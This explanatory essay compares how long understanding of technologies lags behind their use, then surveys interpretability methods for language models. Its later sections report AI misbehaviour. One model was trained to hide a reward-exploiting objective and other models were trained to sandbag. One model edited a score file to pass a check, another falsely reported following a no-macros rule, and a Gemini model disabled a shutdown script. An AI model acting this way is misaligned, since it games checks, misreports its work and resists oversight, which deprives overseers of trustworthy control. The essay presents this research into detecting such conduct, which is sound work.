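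Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested the effect on understanding in an experiment that Anthropic published the same month. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar Python package, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal, since those who asked it to explain things scored much better than those who let it write everything.

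This is decent evidence that people learn less about code they have not written. But the experiment tested beginners with one package for about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how well an experienced team understands a large system after a year. That understanding should also be compared with what such teams had before. Programmers have always inherited code from colleagues who left without explaining it, and hardly anyone had read the other 119 packages in the Java project.

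In Zittrain's terms, AI-written code falls between technical and intellectual debt. People once understood the Royal Bank of Scotland's old software, but anyone using code that a model wrote may be relying on something no one has ever understood. The code is still text that follows known rules, so a programmer can work out what it does or ask another model to explain it. Researchers are also trying to use AI models to explain the internal workings of other models, where they have no such text to start from. In Mokyr's terms, AI makes knowledge about code much easier to get, while fewer people may know it themselves.

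Whether the gap narrows overall probably depends on how carefully people check what they add. A company that puts its savings from AI into review and proof could understand its software better than it did in 2021, while one that uses AI only to write more code will understand a smaller share of what it runs. Nobody has measured which is more common. Counts of newly found flaws can't show this, because they rise both when code gets worse and when people look harder.

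Companies are meanwhile building a new supply chain around AI agents, which use outside tools to search files, send messages or make payments. Many of these tools use a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the standard's public registry, found that the registry keeps no versions of the tools' definitions, which describe what each tool does and how to call it. A programmer who uses npm can choose to keep using an earlier version of a package, but someone who relies on one of these tools can't tell from the registry whether its definition has changed.

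## Why did understanding catch up in some fields and not in others?

It took researchers about nine years after one cancer drug's approval to explain how it works, but after 180 years they still can't fully explain how anaesthetic gases work. A plus sign marks a lag that had not ended by 2026.

| Technology | In use from | Accepted explanation | Explanation lag | Supervision in the meantime | What closed the gap |
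|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | About 1850 | 138 years | Little; US boiler inspections from 1838 | Carnot's ideal engine, as corrected by Clausius and Thomson |
| Anaesthetic gases | 1846 | None | 180+ years | Anaesthetists watching each patient | Still open |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 | 72 years | Doctors, later drug regulators | Vane's tests on lung tissue |
| Lithium | 1949 | None | 77+ years | Regular blood tests | Still open |
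| Paracetamol | 1955 | None | 71+ years | Dose limits and an antidote | Still open |
| Metformin | 1957 | None | 69+ years | Trials and drug regulators | Still open |
| Propofol | 1986 | 2003, target only | 17 years | Anaesthetists watching each patient | Mice with an altered receptor |
| Lenalidomide | 2005 | 2014 | 9 years | Trials and drug regulators | Discovery of its target protein |
| Nuclear reactor | 1942 | 1939 | About −4 years | No gap to cover | Physicists explained fission first |

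The lags for particular failures are mostly shorter.

| Failure | Date | Accepted cause | Incident lag | Supervision in the meantime | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboat boilers | From 1816 | 1836 at the earliest | At least 20 years | None until 1838 | Government-funded experiments |
| Thalidomide | From 1957 | 1961 | 4 years (53 to the mechanism) | Little outside the US | Doctors who noticed a pattern |
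| Comet | January 1954 | June 1954 | 5 months | A grounding that ended too soon | An aircraft in a water tank |
| Aloha Airlines 737 | April 1988 | 1989 | About a year | Routine inspections | An official investigation |
| Flash crash | May 2010 | September 2010, outline only | 5 months; 16+ years for a full account | Trading halts from June 2010 | Trading records, in part |
| Knight Capital | August 2012 | October 2013 | 14 months | The firm's own controls | An SEC investigation |
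| Log4j flaw | 2013 | 2021 | 8 years unnoticed, then days | Volunteer reviewers | One engineer's report |
| Treasury market | October 2014 | None | 12+ years | Several agencies with partial data | Still open |
| XZ backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | 5 weeks | Volunteer maintainers | An engineer curious about slow logins |

### Stable designs and repeatable experiments

Airliners are good evidence that people learn more about something that stays the same. In a book review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, the sociologist John Downer writes that commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year.

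Testing alone could not have brought the rate down so far, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that fails only once in 10,000 hours, engineers need to know what might go wrong in that time. To make it ten times more reliable, they need to know about conditions ten times rarer. The critical systems of a modern airliner average more than a billion hours between failures, or about 114,000 years, and no test can cover everything that might happen in that time. Manufacturers instead spent decades investigating failures. They also kept their designs much the same, so that what they learned from one aircraft still applied to the next. This meant delaying or giving up new materials and layouts that seemed better in theory.

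Share trading has changed much faster. In *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, Kirilenko and Lo calculated that the trading volume of the shares in the Dow Jones index had doubled every 7.5 years over a long period, but every 2.9 years in the most recent decade they studied. Over ten years, volume grows about 2.5-fold at the slower rate and about 11-fold at the faster one. The market may be rather different by the time researchers have explained how it worked in a given year.

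Lithium is the obvious counterexample to the idea that understanding catches up when the thing being studied stays the same. The element doesn't change, and researchers have had 77 years to study its effect on mania. But they also have to explain mania itself, which differs between patients and doesn't occur in quite the human form in any laboratory animal. It may matter more whether researchers can reproduce what they are trying to explain, as they could with the Comet's failure but not with the flash crash.

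### Instruments, money and duty

Penicillin, aspirin and morphine were explained close together in time, which suggests that better instruments can end several long lags at once. But the same tools have not settled how metformin works. Carnot needed no new instrument, because he reasoned about an engine that nobody could build. The Log4j flaw went unnoticed for eight years, even though anyone can read source code without special equipment.

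Somebody also has to want the explanation enough to pay for it. Airlines and manufacturers spent heavily on studying accidents and near misses, and Downer adds that they had to be willing to accept findings of fault, which organisations resist. The US Treasury paid for the boiler experiments of the 1830s. The incentive is weaker with medicines, since a company that already sells a drug may gain little from finding out how it works.

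But paying people to investigate doesn't guarantee an answer. Five US agencies spent nine months studying twelve minutes of unusual trading in the Treasury market in 2014 and found no single cause. People also sometimes find problems they weren't paid to look for, as Freund did with the XZ backdoor.

### Disasters and adversaries

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why the accident astonished engineers. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps around the edges to stop a tear from spreading. The design could survive a crack of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets but believed that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. But many small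 cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one.

The official report came out the following year, so this disaster, like the Comet's, led quickly to an explanation. The thalidomide disaster led to a new American drug law within a year, but researchers took another 48 years to find out how the drug harms embryos. No disaster prompted the work on aspirin. Disasters seem to speed up explanations of what went wrong much more than explanations of how a technology works. New rules come even faster, as trading halts did after the flash crash.

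An opponent who adapts can also make a system harder to explain. The XZ attacker and Sarao both worked against people who might have caught them, and such contests are normal in markets even when nobody breaks the law. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes how firms design their programs to watch and respond to one another's.

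Adversaries probably do more to make explanations go out of date than to prevent them. Freund and others explained the XZ backdoor within weeks, although the attacker had tried to hide it. Researchers worked out how penicillin kills bacteria even though bacteria evolve resistance to it. But a supervisor who learns how one spoofer works will be looking for the wrong pattern when the next one uses a different method.

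None of these five causes separates the short lags from the long ones. Most of the failures that people explained fastest involved something they could run again or take apart, such as an aircraft, a server or a compression package. Three of the four medicines still unexplained act on consciousness, mood or pain, which researchers can't measure directly in an animal. The fourth, metformin, doesn't fit this pattern, because researchers can easily measure a mouse's blood glucose.

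### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee, however well people run them. He developed the idea after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Perrow thought such accidents come from the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to intervene. Downer gives the example of an assembly line, which is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the failure of its sociology department won't make the physics department fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

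At Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were closed too, and a tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Then a relief valve stuck while its own light wrongly indicated that it was working. Each fault was ordinary, and the odds against this exact combination were enormous. But a large plant has a vast number of possible combinations. If there were a billion of them, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one would be

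1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%.

Investigators can explain an accident like this completely and still learn little from it. Engineers learn nothing new about valves when one sticks, and the same combination of failures will probably never happen again. Downer contrasts these accidents with what he calls epistemic accidents, in which engineers relied on a well-founded belief that turned out to be false. The Aloha failure was one, and the Comet looks like another. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur until somebody finds the mistake, so explaining one can make every similar aircraft safer. Two failures can therefore have equally short incident lags but improve understanding by very different amounts. Knight Capital's loss was closer to Perrow's kind, because several ordinary mistakes combined to cause it and programmers learned little new from it.

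Min and Borch argue that the flash crash also fits Perrow's theory. American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges and over 40 other venues, and the fastest programs respond in millionths of a second. Perrow warned that safety devices can add new interactions, and this seems to have happened in 2010. Delays at the New York Stock Exchange made prices look unreliable, so many firms' programs stopped trading as a precaution, which left even fewer buyers. Orders rerouted to Nasdaq overwhelmed its systems. But another safety device, the five-second pause in Chicago, may have ended the crash.

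A long incident lag doesn't require a complex system. Steamboat boilers are fairly simple, yet engineers argued for decades about why they exploded. Perrow applied his theory sparingly. According to Downer, Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, and Min and Borch note that he blamed the 2008 financial crisis on wrongdoing.

### The reply from high-reliability research

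In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on the group's research into American air traffic control, the navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian power company to argue that such organisations were far more reliable than existing theory implied they could be. Later researchers in this tradition attributed the success to habits such as reporting small errors and letting the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

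*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these organisations don't disprove Perrow's theory, because their systems were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The people in these organisations also understood their technology unusually well. The paper quotes La Porte and Consolini's own statement that these people "know almost everything technical about what they are doing."

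If that is right, high-reliability research is poor evidence that good management can replace understanding. Dulac and colleagues contrast its cases with the space shuttle. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, but still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove a layer of protection, and over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

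Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He was right that backup devices can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to a Michigan reactor for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can simplify a system, loosen its couplings or replace a dangerous material. They can also limit the harm from accidents whose causes they didn't foresee, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

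Good habits inside each firm may not be enough if the danger comes from how firms interact. Min and Borch studied Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that had adopted high-reliability principles. They think more firms should do the same, but warn that this could sometimes make markets less stable. A careful firm stops trading when its data look wrong, and if every careful firm does so at once, nobody is left to buy.

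### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but that people don't yet know enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He was concerned with how people learn about a technology's harms, which they can do without knowing how it works.

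Log4j fits this well, because the flaw would have been easy to remove in 2013, when few programs contained it, and was very hard to remove by 2021. Thalidomide fits less well, because Grünenthal withdrew it the year doctors identified the harm. Patients could use other sedatives, and no other products depended on thalidomide. Drug regulators also avoid part of the dilemma by making companies look for harms before a drug goes on sale, when regulators can still refuse it.

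*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often manageable. The article treats aviation and nuclear power as successes, although Collingridge regarded nuclear power as one of the clearest examples of the dilemma. In both fields, strong control made up for weak knowledge. A few competent organisations ran the equipment, almost everyone agreed that it was dangerous, and engineers could add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which would be needed. The article estimates that Chernobyl will eventually have killed about 4,000 people, whereas air pollution from American coal power stations killed some 13,200 in 2010 alone. It warns, however, that a few decades with few deaths can't prove that a system is safe if its worst accidents are very rare.

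According to the same article, regulators had the most trouble when scientists discovered a new way for something familiar to cause harm. People had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for decades before Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then industries depended on them, and scientists had to defend a new mechanism against companies that stood to lose money. A new technology that causes a familiar kind of pollution is easier to regulate. Regulators may therefore gain more from learning how a technology does harm than from learning how it works, and they can learn how it does harm long before anyone knows how it works, as happened with paracetamol.

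Genus and Stirling complain that people cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect the remedies he proposed. He wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse. That favours low fixed costs, many small units rather than a few enormous ones, and keeping alternatives available. He also wanted people to go on questioning technologies already in wide use. Critics say he never explained how those affected would get a say or how they could overcome powerful interests. A patient can usually switch from one painkiller to another, but the long fight over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail shows how hard it can be to change even the records kept about an established technology.

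### Has technology outgrown understanding?

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, thinks we will never fully understand some technologies. In *Tech's Not Our God. Or Our Devil* (2016), he argues that many systems are now so complicated and interconnected that even the people who build and maintain them can't fully understand them. In a RealClearBooks interview, *Technology is Too Complicated* (2016), he quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who says that each expert knows a piece but nobody can comprehend the whole.

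Arbesman's opening example is 8 July 2015, when computer trouble grounded United Airlines' flights, stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange and took down the *Wall Street Journal*'s website. These failures are weak evidence for his claim, because United soon blamed a faulty router, and by the next day the exchange had traced its halt to a mismatch between a software update and the settings of other computers. But these quick explanations don't refute him either, since he is concerned with whether anyone understands the whole system.

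He also says that technology has reached a "tipping point", largely because of computers. It is hard to say when this happened. His own article describes a 1977 visit to a French particle accelerator, where a scientist said nobody completely understood the machine. In a 1987 conversation quoted in Eurozine, the computer scientist Klaus Haefner complained that more and more systems were too complicated for anyone to get a proper picture of them.

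Usually nobody can explain a whole program, which makes the software supply chain the best case for Arbesman, but people often need much less than full understanding. Carnot could say what no steam engine would do without knowing the details of any particular one. A programmer can prove that one part of an operating system is correct and ignore the rest. Such knowledge lets people predict some behaviour under new conditions, even if they can't understand the whole system.

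Hillis assumes that somebody understands each piece. That may no longer be true of trading programs that learn their own rules. Borch drew on 213 interviews with people in automated trading and found that users of some of these programs lacked insight into how and why the rules arose.

Arbesman proposes studying complicated technology as biologists study living things, by observing it closely and accepting that our understanding will stay incomplete. The history of medicines suggests that this approach can work but may be very slow.

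### How far can these cases be trusted?

Eighteen cases are too few to separate five causes that often occur together. Airliners, for example, have stable designs, good instruments, well-funded investigators and a history of disasters, so nobody can tell from aviation alone which of these mattered most. Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) concludes that aviation's methods transfer to other technologies much less easily than people assume.

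The cases are also famous, which biases the two tables in opposite directions. The medicines are mostly hard cases, so the typical medicine probably has a shorter lag. Famous failures attract investigators, but hardly anyone investigated the thousands of tiny crashes that Johnson and colleagues counted in American shares, so the typical market failure may never be explained.

Technologies that failed and disappeared are mostly missing from this comparison. Airlines stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and experts still disagree about exactly how the fire started. There was less reason to find out once nobody wanted to fly in them. High-reliability research has a similar problem. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, researchers chose organisations that could have had a catastrophe many times but had not. Dulac and colleagues add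 that almost any dangerous organisation still in business would qualify, since the authorities would have closed the others.

Lags that are still running cause a further error, which statisticians can partly correct. Apart from the nuclear reactor, the first table has four finished lags, averaging 59 years, and four open ones, which already average 99. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. It multiplies together the share of cases that get past each point at which an explanation arrived:

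after 17 years: 6/8 = 0.75 still unexplained

after 72 years: 0.75 × 3/4 ≈ 0.56

after 138 years: 0.56 × 1/2 ≈ 0.28

The second step, at 72 years, leaves out metformin and paracetamol because neither has been in use that long yet. Of the four technologies that remain, researchers explained one, aspirin, at 72 years. Lithium is left out of the third step because it hasn't been in use long enough either. The share still unexplained first falls below half at 138 years, so that is the estimated median lag. Among only the technologies that have been explained, the median is under 45 years.

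The 138-year figure is unreliable as a forecast. It comes from eight well-known cases, and replacing one could change it by decades. The method also assumes that a drug launched in 2005 will take as long to explain as one launched in 1899, which is doubtful now that researchers have better instruments.

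## How much of a frontier model can researchers explain today?

Large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, so their explanation lag is still short compared with that of most medicines. Researchers can already explain some of what these models do. In a few cases they can change one internal step and correctly predict how the answer will change. But most of what happens inside a frontier model remains unexplained, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of it they understand.

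A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called an activation. Each of the model's many layers reads the activations and adds to them. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a score for every token that could come next. A developer can record all of these numbers, so the difficulty is working out what they mean.

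Neurons, the small units in each layer that respond to particular inputs, can be hard to interpret because some respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early version of the image classifier that mistook a cat for guacamole. One of its neurons responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. If that is right, people have to disentangle the concepts before they can read them.

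### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to do this disentangling. It approximates an activation *x* as a sum of fixed patterns called features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is the pattern for one feature, each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder to match *x* closely while using only a few features at a time, so almost all the *f*s are zero. Then a person or another AI model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and names the feature.

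In 2023 Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language and DNA sequences. The following year they extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it far above its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes.

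Researchers usually report how closely such a method matches the activations as the variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes Anthropic's use of sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal activations as combinations of features, on Claude 3 Sonnet. The approximation explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. Some concepts had no identifiable feature. The model could list all of London's boroughs, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model predicted text only about as well as one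 trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Tracing circuits

Identifying a feature doesn't explain how one thing leads to another, much as knowing a drug's target doesn't explain how the drug produces its effect. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model in which features replaced the neurons, added back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they swapped the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, as their explanation predicted.

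The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's explanation of how it reached a correct answer can therefore be wrong.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words. The method also could not explain why the model drew on particular earlier words at each step, because it treated those as given.

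### Natural language autoencoders

Two methods published in 2026 produce readable text without requiring researchers to first name millions of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the first, which starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, assuming that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of its information.

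This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained the copies on summaries written by another model, which gave a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

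The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before anything in the question suggested it. This made the researchers suspect that some training questions had been translated into English without their answers, and when they looked for such examples, they found them.

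The researchers could also change what the model did by editing a description. In a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned rabbits before it started that line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes, turned the old and new descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

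The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. When the model processed a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the model's input text. They can't check claims about the model's plans or suspicions in the same way, though supervisors care most about those claims.

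The method also requires a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so it is impractical to apply it to every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's second method, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a tiny change to an activation would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand texts:

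Jₗ = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t), for all t′ at or after t

Averaging removes effects specific to one text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by Jₗ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The lens displays the highest-scoring words.

When researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Claude therefore uses one internal representation for several kinds of answer, and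 someone who knows this can predict how the same replacement would affect a question nobody has tried. This meets the standard for explanatory understanding, at least for simple facts.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude could still write fluently, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. When they changed "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but continued the passage in Spanish, and the lens can't explain how.

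The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Some of the texts used to calculate the average add more noise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) reduced this problem by sorting activations into groups, calculating a Jacobian for each group and mostly discarding the bad ones. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, replicated some of the original findings on a model with public weights, so those findings don't depend on Anthropic's tests alone.

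### Can investigators find a hidden objective?

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test that is more useful to a supervisor than explaining a rhyme or an animal's legs. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this aim.

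Four other teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure alone doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic thinks the data was crucial, because the successful teams all found the few documents that described the invented errors.

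The best team needed just one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a prompt about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until it found one linked to those documents. Anthropic's researchers later found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the prompt, so the team's success is weaker evidence than it first seemed that a sparse autoencoder can extract what a model is hiding. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. A search for the recipe found only more recipes, but the features active as the model wrote it included one for reward-model errors.

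Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained their interpretability tools on general text that did not include the documents about invented errors. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could find the hidden objective without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model errors in general.

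This is the best evidence so far that reading a model's activations can reveal something that investigators couldn't look up. But the researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had located the concept. When they read a later layer, the descriptions did not mention reward models. An investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model won't know which layer to read. The researchers had also planted the problem themselves, so there was a single correct answer to find.

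A game that the UK AI Security Institute and others played in 2025 went less well. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, or "sandbag". The opposing team could not consistently tell them from models that were simply weak, whether by studying their answers or by using simple methods to look inside them. Extra training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some of the weak ones, so it could raise false alarms.

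### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has used these methods on models it was about to release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to do a sum with a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Natural language descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. Circuit tracing, a quite different method, supported the same explanation.

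In another test, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. While it did this, the words "manipulation" and "realistic" appeared in the Jacobian lens. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction not to use macros (short reusable pieces of code) and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading whoever graded the work, though the model never mentioned this in anything it wrote.

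These cases are useful but hard to weigh, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish and hasn't reported how often the methods suggest bad intentions where there are none. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) identifies a related problem in the published report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic used two main sets of tools to study the model's misbehaviour but didn't report results from both for the most important episodes. Readers therefore can't tell whether certain patterns inside the model work like emotions or only track the kind of situation it is in.

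### The dead salmon problem

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The scan data appeared to show activity in the salmon's brain. A scan measures thousands of points, so some will seem active by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons, which many at the time did not do.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness. Several of its standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of a network whose weights are still random, even though such a network has learned nothing to explain. In a paper earlier that year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random and fully trained language models, then used an AI model to name the features and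 test the names. The features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones.

A random network still receives real text, so a feature that responds to a particular word can get an accurate name even if the network doesn't use the feature. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found part of the model's reasoning. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test explanations against a random network, much as a drug trial tests a drug against a placebo. An experiment such as replacing France with China is less open to this objection, because a random network can't name a capital.

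Google DeepMind's researchers found a more practical problem in early 2025 when they tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. They compared detectors built on the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training examples. The feature-based detectors did worse on these new kinds. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a detector built from meaningful parts ought to cope better with unfamiliar cases.

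As a result, the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful for finding things nobody was looking for, and Anthropic has continued to develop them. In June, *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) presented a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In September 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking. On 1 December his team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

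In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the instructions said that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine the model's activations to explain the behaviour.

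Anthropic announced a similar change almost exactly a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs people who can investigate why. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and to understand how training will affect later behaviour.

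Neither laboratory says a full explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind's team wants part of the field to keep trying, and accepts that curiosity-driven research has sometimes been very fruitful. Like the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, the new approach addresses narrow, urgent questions, and it may well be the quicker way to make models safer. The risk, as Mokyr would expect, is that its tools will be hard to repair if a new kind of model breaks them.

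### Are neural networks already clean?

While the laboratories were lowering their ambitions, one of the researchers who had first studied individual neurons became more optimistic. Nick Cammarata worked on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. For example, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron that responded to cats and cars was really responding to a V shape that both share.

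Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, which seemed to be strong evidence of superposition. Cammarata blames the network's design, which overloaded its later layers, and the weak tools available at the time. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

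If he is right, researchers can study a model directly, without sparse autoencoders, which introduce their own errors. Two later papers give him some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons in language models fire only occasionally, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions help predict when they will fire. All of these researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire.

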